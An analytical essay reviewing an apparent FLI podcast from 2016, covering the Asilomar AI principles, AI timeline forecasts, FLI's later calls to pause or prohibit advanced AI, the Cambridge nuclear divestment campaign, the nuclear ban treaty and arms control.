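FLI carried out its main plan for 2017 in January, when it held the Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar in California. The event began with a two-day workshop for FLI's grant recipients. FLI counted 146 people at the main conference, slightly fewer than the roughly 160 given in its previous annual report. They included Elon Musk, Google's co-founder Larry Page, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

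FLI brought a draft list of principles, which the participants argued over and edited into the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. These cover subjects from research culture and privacy to superintelligence. By the end of the year, 1,273 AI researchers had signed them.

Tegmark wrote that the principles had "real teeth" because they mention superintelligence, existential risk and AI systems that improve themselves, where the 2015 letter had been vague. Nobody enforces the principles, but they are still the best evidence that FLI was winning acceptance for its central worry, only months after AAAI had told the White House that most researchers were sceptical. FLI could have been gaining acceptance while most researchers remained sceptical, since a thousand signatories are not a majority of the field, and a researcher who thinks superintelligence is centuries away can still agree that it should benefit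 everyone.

On the podcast, Mallah promised resources to help people "visualize" research on AI safety. Soon afterwards he produced a map that arranges hundreds of technical topics in a hierarchy, with nearly 500 references. The map would have helped newcomers, who until then had to piece the field together from scattered papers. It also supports Aguirre's remark that the work had become hard to keep track of.

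Chita-Tegmark's hopes fared less well. She wanted social scientists to start systematically studying her questions about jobs, well-being and privacy in 2017. She also wanted to know how much people should withdraw from technology. Tegmark agreed, writing in the institute's annual report for 2016 that the field needed to "extend into the social sciences".

FLI had already funded a little of this, including a summit on job automation, and it invited economists and a psychologist to Asilomar. But it focused its second grants competition, which opened in December 2017, on the safety of human-level and more capable AI rather than on the questions Chita-Tegmark called "very important". That was a defensible choice for an organisation concerned with extinction, and other funders were more likely to pay for research on jobs and privacy.

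### How long do we have?

FLI's choice between these subjects depended partly on how soon human-level AI would arrive, so Aguirre wants better forecasts. He says on the podcast that if human-level AI is infinitely far away, people should worry less about it and spend more on the other risks, which are "definitely happening". If it is eight years away, "we should be freaking out right now". He thinks most people expect it in thirty or fifty years, "which feels kind of comfortable" but is not really a long time.

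This is sensible, but forecasters usually cannot name a single date, and even a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI within eight years would justify considerable alarm. Very early research may also address the wrong kind of system. For example, few of FLI's first grants involved deep learning. A long wait is therefore a reason to save some of the money as well as to spend it on other risks.

Aguirre's figure of thirty to fifty years fairly reflected respectable opinion. President Obama gave nearly the same range that autumn, "three decades, five decades", in an interview that MIRI quotes. But the White House report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, only 24 years away. That is hard to reconcile with the covering letter, which calls it "very unlikely" within 20 years. A researcher who believed both would have to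 place almost all of that 50 percent in the four years from 2036 to 2040.

By late 2026, these guesses could be compared with measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025 and had since reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

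A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. At METR's rate, models would reach that length in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028, less than twelve years after the podcast. But the pace may not hold, and METR's tasks are largely software tasks. Human-level AI would also have to handle work whose results are hard to check, and people disagree about whether it would need to do physical work as well. METR's figures therefore do not give a date for human-level AI, though they make thirty years from 2016, let alone fifty, look much too long.

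Human-level AI had not arrived by December 2024, when Aguirre's eight-year forecast ended. Still, anyone who acted on that forecast would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who relaxed because of the fifty-year one.

### From safety research to limits on AI

In 2016 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not want to slow AI down. Its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* said the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter" by supporting safety research. This position was helpful to an organisation that wanted AI researchers as allies, and also to opponents of regulation. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, quoted the line to the White House in a reply that dismissed "fanciful doomsday scenarios" and urged officials not to endanger the technology's development.

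FLI's methods began to change before its position did. In 2017 it spent 26 percent of its budget, or about $520,000, on outreach and education, up from 7 percent the year before. With *Slaughterbots* and the letters on weapons, FLI was trying to restrict a use of AI, but not AI itself.

The break came in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. FLI quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said that this was not happening. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer paused its training.

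In October 2025 FLI went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. FLI advertised the signers as AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, national security staff and actors, among others. At Asilomar, FLI had mainly counted the signatures of AI researchers, but now it was appealing directly to people outside the field.

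Aguirre had made the case at greater length that spring in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he argued that developers should not build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and proposed legal caps on the computing power used for AI. This follows from what he said on the podcast, because he had always thought that alarm would be justified if advanced AI was coming soon, and he now expected it soon. The change also fits Tegmark's description of a race against technology, since people can win that race by slowing the technology down.

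Critics objected to the 2023 letter for several reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose paper on the dangers of language models FLI had cited in the letter, said it dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. FLI replied that it took present harms seriously too. There was some support for this in the letter, which also asked for independent audits, watermarks on AI-made content and liability for harm, so the disagreement was largely about which dangers to emphasize.

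LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, argued that a pause would hold back useful research and that governments should regulate products instead. FLI had tried to meet this objection in the letter by calling for a pause only in the race to build ever-larger models, not in AI development in general. This only partly answers the objection, since many of the most useful products turned out to depend on the larger models. FLI's reply is stronger if the danger can arise inside a laboratory before there is any product to regulate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

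FLI still supports research. The Future of Life Institute's *Our position on AI* lists its grants and fellowships alongside work on governance tools built into computer hardware. These tools might help with the hardest practical objection to a prohibition, that governments could not tell whether their rivals were obeying it. They would not help get governments to agree to one in the first place. In Geneva, 98 states wanted binding rules on a single class of weapon, but two military powers blocked them.

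## The campaign against nuclear weapons

On the podcast, Conn introduces FLI's nuclear campaign as the source of one of its greatest accomplishments of the year. Perry says FLI had "great success" in helping Cambridge, Massachusetts, to divest its $1 billion portfolio from companies that make nuclear weapons, which means selling holdings in them or refusing to buy any. The city council voted unanimously to divest, but a board controlled the money and still held some of the shares when Tegmark visited it almost six months later.

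### The vote in Cambridge

The campaign started with an email to the mayor, Denise Simmons. *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion From Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign* (Perry, 2016) reports that she met Tegmark and Perry on 19 January 2016 and was enthusiastic. They drafted a resolution with her and her assistant, then spent two months gathering support from residents and peace groups.

FLI also wrote a 207-page report on the city's investments. Its list of nuclear weapons producers came largely from *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, an annual report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. FLI checked the list against the holdings of socially responsible mutual funds to show that the city had alternatives. Students helped with the research, according to a participant's account in Truthout.

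Perry's main example of a bad investment was Honeywell, which he said was responsible for building Trident II missiles. Lockheed Martin builds those missiles, but Honeywell is still a valid example because it runs a government plant in Kansas City that makes non-nuclear parts for warheads.

The council voted on 21 March, after about an hour of public testimony, most of it in favour. Simmons announced the result on 2 April at a conference on nuclear war at MIT, where she said, "Not in our name!" The US Conference of Mayors commended Cambridge that summer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *U.S. Conference of Mayors Supports Cambridge Nuclear Divestment* (2016).

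In the order, printed in the Cambridge City Council's *Text of Orders* (2016), the council went on record as opposing the investment of the city's retirement fund in anyone who makes or upgrades nuclear weapons. It asked the city manager to organise a public forum on divestment, work with the retirement board "to ensure divestment", and report back. The order did not bind the board. In 2013, too, the council could only ask the city manager to urge the board to consider selling its fossil fuel shares, as Conway reported in *City Council Moves To Explore Fossil Fuels Divestment*.

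Perry knew this in April 2016, when he described the vote as "recommending" divestment, although his headline was less careful. By December the qualification was gone. FLI's allies also left it out. Don't Bank on the Bomb (2016) announced that the council had voted "to divest their $1Bn pension fund".

### What the retirement board did

The Cambridge City Council's *2016 City Council Index* (2016) lists the city manager's reply on 1 August, when the council placed it on file without further action.

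Tegmark and Perry went to the retirement board themselves on 12 September. According to the minutes, which the campaign group NuclearBan.US has put online, Tegmark said he hoped to help the board move towards divestment and offered to analyse its holdings for free. The chairman replied that the board had a legal duty to maximise returns for the fund's members and could not tell its managers which stocks to buy or avoid.

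The board did have a legal duty to its members. The Somerville Retirement Board, in the neighboring city, cited the same kind of constraint when it discussed fossil fuels, saying that state law required it to act "for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits" to members. But as Tegmark argued, such a duty need not rule out divestment that costs members nothing. He had found that only about 2 percent of the holdings were problematic, the largest of them in Lockheed Martin. The board could also have left its current managers alone and looked for new ones who already avoided nuclear weapons. Tegmark offered to put the board in touch with socially responsible funds and said he had no objection to a gradual approach.

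The fund was worth $1.143 billion at the end of that month, according to the Cambridge Retirement Board's *Minutes of the meeting held on November 28, 2016* (2016). Two percent of that is about $23 million, or $20 million using FLI's round figure of $1 billion. The headline figure of $1 billion was therefore about fifty times the amount that would have moved. PAX defended the larger number on the grounds that the decision "effectively removes US$ 1 billion from possible investment" in these companies. That would fairly describe a binding ban on the whole fund, which Cambridge did not have.

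Perry had reached a similar estimate from the number of companies involved. He noted that 1.8 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were directly involved in making nuclear weapons, and concluded that divesting would affect only a minuscule part of the portfolio. Tegmark's analysis of the actual holdings was better evidence, because 1.8 percent of the index is nine companies, and nine very large companies could make up much more than 1.8 percent of a fund's value.

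Two practical difficulties also came up at the meeting. The chairman noted that, according to Tegmark's own report, a socially responsible fund run by the firm Neuberger held nuclear weapons companies directly. Jim Monagle, a board member, worried that other groups would bring their own lists of objectionable companies. He found it easier when the state legislature passed an unambiguous ban, as it had for tobacco.

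The minutes show no vote on Tegmark's request, and no record of a later sale has come to light. Cambridge eventually held a public forum of the kind the council had asked for. The City of Cambridge's programme for January 2018 lists Perry speaking on how individuals could divest their own savings, and a state representative on "Tackling the State Legislature". By then the campaigners were apparently focusing on investors and politicians who could act without the board.

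The Future of Life Institute had an app that let individual investors enter the names of their mutual funds and see whether the funds held shares in nuclear weapons producers, directly or indirectly. At the end of 2016, the institute called it "a work in progress". The app addressed the problem the chairman had raised, that an investor who relied on the words "socially responsible" in a fund's description could own part of a missile maker without knowing it.

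### Money and stigma

Campaigners give two reasons why divestment might reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. It could deprive the producers of money, or it could make their business disreputable, so that companies leave it and politicians stop paying for it.

The first reason is weak. When a pension fund sells shares in Lockheed Martin, another investor buys them, and the company loses no money. Divestment can hurt the company only if so many investors refuse its shares that the price falls and raising new capital becomes more expensive. Lockheed Martin was worth more than $70 billion in 2016, so even if the whole $23 million had been in its shares, Cambridge would have been selling about 0.03% of the company.

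Research on much larger campaigns suggests the same. In 1999 the economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the boycott of South Africa under apartheid and found little discernible effect on the share prices of companies that did business there. In 2021 the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that socially conscious investors had not raised the cost of capital for the companies they avoid enough to change what those companies do.

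Tegmark's argument relied mainly on stigma. He told the board that social pressure had largely driven American companies out of the land mine and cluster bomb business. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, had announced two weeks earlier that it would stop making them, but this example does not appear in the minutes.

Textron itself cited falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The White House had blocked transfers of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia that spring, after reports of civilian deaths in Yemen. This partly supports Tegmark, because public revulsion had probably helped change the politics. But the pressure seems to have reached Textron through its customers, and there is little sign that it came through the stock market.

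A maker of nuclear weapons is in a different position because its customer is its own government, which wants the weapons, plans decades ahead and will pay whatever the work costs. If one contractor left out of shame, the government could hire another. Stigma would have to change the minds of voters and officials, which share sales by pension funds can do only indirectly. Zarro (2025), in *How Philadelphia Joined the Global Movement for Nuclear Weapons Divestment*, credits cities and states that sold South African holdings with turning opinion in Congress, which imposed sanctions in 1986. That is compatible with the finding about share prices, since a boycott can succeed politically even if it fails financially. However, the effect of divestment is hard to separate from that of the protests, strikes and news reports of the time.

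There is little sign of such a change over nuclear weapons. In 2016 FLI protested against a plan to spend about $1 trillion on the American arsenal over thirty years. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that operating and modernising it would cost $946 billion over the next ten years. The estimates do not cover exactly the same things, and inflation accounts for some of the difference, but the programme has not shrunk.

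### Other cities, and the state

Perry said he wanted to take the campaign to new cities and universities in 2017. Other groups did so over the following years and kept meeting the obstacle FLI had met in Cambridge.

New York is the largest case. In December 2021, its council passed a resolution calling on the city's comptroller to have the city's pension funds divest. According to *Nuclear Weapon Divestment*, a guide by Physicians for Social Responsibility, the city divested nearly $500 million of those funds that month. This claim has the same weakness as Perry's, because the resolution called for a sale but did not carry one out.

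Philadelphia's campaigners were franker than FLI about what they had achieved. Zarro, who works for one of the groups involved, says a coalition of 29 organisations campaigned for six years. They first approached the pension board without success, then turned to the city council because its members have to win elections. In April 2025, after a councillor asked about it at a budget hearing, the board disclosed that it had about $99 million, or 0.7751 percent of its $12.8 billion, invested in 24 nuclear weapons producers. The council unanimously passed a divestment resolution on 20 November 2025. Zarro calls the resolution non-binding and writes that "the campaign is not over". FLI could have described the outcome in Cambridge the same way.

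Many American cities cannot sell such shares because their pensions are part of a state system, so PSR suggests other measures. Oakland and Berkeley in California moved city money out of US Treasury bonds, which help pay for nuclear weapons, and into bonds from federal agencies. Takoma Park in Maryland checks every company that bids for a city contract, while Madison in Wisconsin checks only bidders for large contracts. These measures are modest, and all the cities with limits on contracts allow exceptions. But a city council can adopt them on its own authority, so they are more dependable than a request to a pension board.

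A state law would settle the matter for state pension funds, as Monagle had pointed out in 2016. Massachusetts legislators proposed one in *Massachusetts 2019 S1516 Introduced* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2019). The bill covered the pooled fund that the state manages, including the local pension money in it, but not money that a city's board invested through its own managers, as Cambridge's did.

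That bill did not become law. On 18 November 2025, two days before the vote in Philadelphia, campaigners returned to a legislative committee to support a broader bill, which would divest public pension funds from weapons of mass destruction. In *Massachusetts Should Divest from Armageddon*, Harrison (2025) told the committee that the state had divested five times before, over South Africa, Northern Ireland, tobacco, Sudan and Iran. These precedents show that the legislature can divest, but none of them involved an industry with major employers in Massachusetts. Harrison himself mentioned that engineers at Draper Labs, in Cambridge, design submarine-launched missiles.

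### A ban without the nuclear powers

Tegmark's second piece of good nuclear news is that the United Nations General Assembly voted, he says, "in November" to start negotiations about nuclear weapons. He has the month wrong, since the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on 27 October, by 123 votes to 38 with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed the decision on 23 December, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions.

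He also understates what the Assembly decided, though he had overstated what happened on autonomous weapons. He says the question was whether countries should ultimately phase nuclear weapons out, or whether those without them should stigmatise building more. The Assembly had called a conference to negotiate a "legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination".

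FLI supported the negotiations with an open letter that thousands of scientists signed. The negotiators worked fast, and on 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. Countries that join promise never to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined.

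None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that a ban would not address the security problems that make countries rely on nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to prevent an attack. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so this one has not removed any warheads. For the same reason, PSR is wrong to describe American weapons companies as "in violation of" it.

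Supporters of the ban never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once. They again looked to the treaties on land mines and cluster bombs. The United States refused to join those too, but American companies later stopped making cluster bombs. Zarro reports that fewer financial institutions have invested in nuclear weapons since the treaty came into force. That would be progress in stigmatizing the weapons, but the remaining investors could still hold as many shares as the larger group did.

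### War by accident

Tegmark calls an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia a "small but horrible risk", but he does not explain on the podcast how one could happen.

The danger comes from both countries keeping some of their silo-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. Missiles in underground silos are easy targets, and each side fears losing them in a surprise attack, so it wants to be able to launch them before incoming warheads arrive. Perry put the number of weapons on this kind of alert at about 1,800. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. A president who receives a warning may therefore have only a few minutes to decide whether it is real, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

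On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a false alarm that reached the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than their earlier rockets, and to Russian radar operators its path looked like that of an American missile launched from a submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified the Russian government in advance, but the message had not reached the radar operators. Officers activated the briefcase from which Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes they saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and the alert ended.

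Tegmark takes such incidents as evidence of how close war has come. They can also be read as evidence that the safeguards work, since people and procedures prevented war in every case. Analysts disagree about how near Yeltsin came to a real decision. But the safeguards have to work every time, and a small annual risk can become intolerable over a lifetime. If the chance of an accidental war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40 percent. Nobody knows the true annual figure, and it could be far lower.

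The Norwegian incident also bears on Tegmark's hopes for 2017, because it happened when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. That probably made Yeltsin more willing to believe there had been a mistake, so Tegmark was right to care about those relations. But good relations did not prevent the false alarm, and by 1995 they had not led either side to take its missiles off alert.

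### The best year in a long time

Tegmark found "a glimmer of hope" in President-elect Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin both signalling that they wanted to get along better. If that led to serious progress in reducing nuclear arms, he said, 2017 would be the best year for nuclear weapons in a long time.

The forecast was conditional, and the condition already looked doubtful when the episode came out. On 22 December 2016, Putin called for Russia to strengthen its nuclear forces, and Trump wrote the same day that the United States must "greatly strengthen and expand" its own. Tegmark may have recorded his answer before then, and Conn published it eight days later without comment.

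In 2017 the United States and Russia did not agree on any new reductions in their nuclear arsenals. North Korea tested its most powerful bomb so far and its first intercontinental missiles, and Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". The year's main achievement in disarmament was the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which both Trump and Putin rejected.

The longer-term record is worse. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, which since 1987 had banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. That left New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Joe Biden and Putin extended it for five years in 2021, but Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, a year after he invaded Ukraine. In September 2025 he offered to keep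 to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, and Trump said this sounded like a good idea. In October 2025, as Zarro notes, Trump also announced that he intended to resume American nuclear tests after a pause of more than thirty years. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

Trump and Putin often spoke warmly of each other, so Tegmark had read their signals correctly, but he was wrong to expect arms control to follow. A treaty also depends on whether each side trusts the other to comply, what the military wants to build, and third countries. American officials, for instance, increasingly wanted any new agreement to include China, which refused.

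Tegmark twice gives the number of nuclear weapons as 14,000, while FLI's New Year post has "over 15,000". In its annual estimates, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the world total at 15,395 in January 2016 and 14,935 in January 2017. FLI's figure fits the 2016 estimate. The United States and Russia had about 13,800 of the 2017 total, so Tegmark's number is about right for those two countries but too low for the world.

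By January 2025, SIPRI's estimate of the world's nuclear warheads had fallen to 12,241. The decline came mainly from the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads. Over the same eight years, China's arsenal grew from about 270 to about 600.
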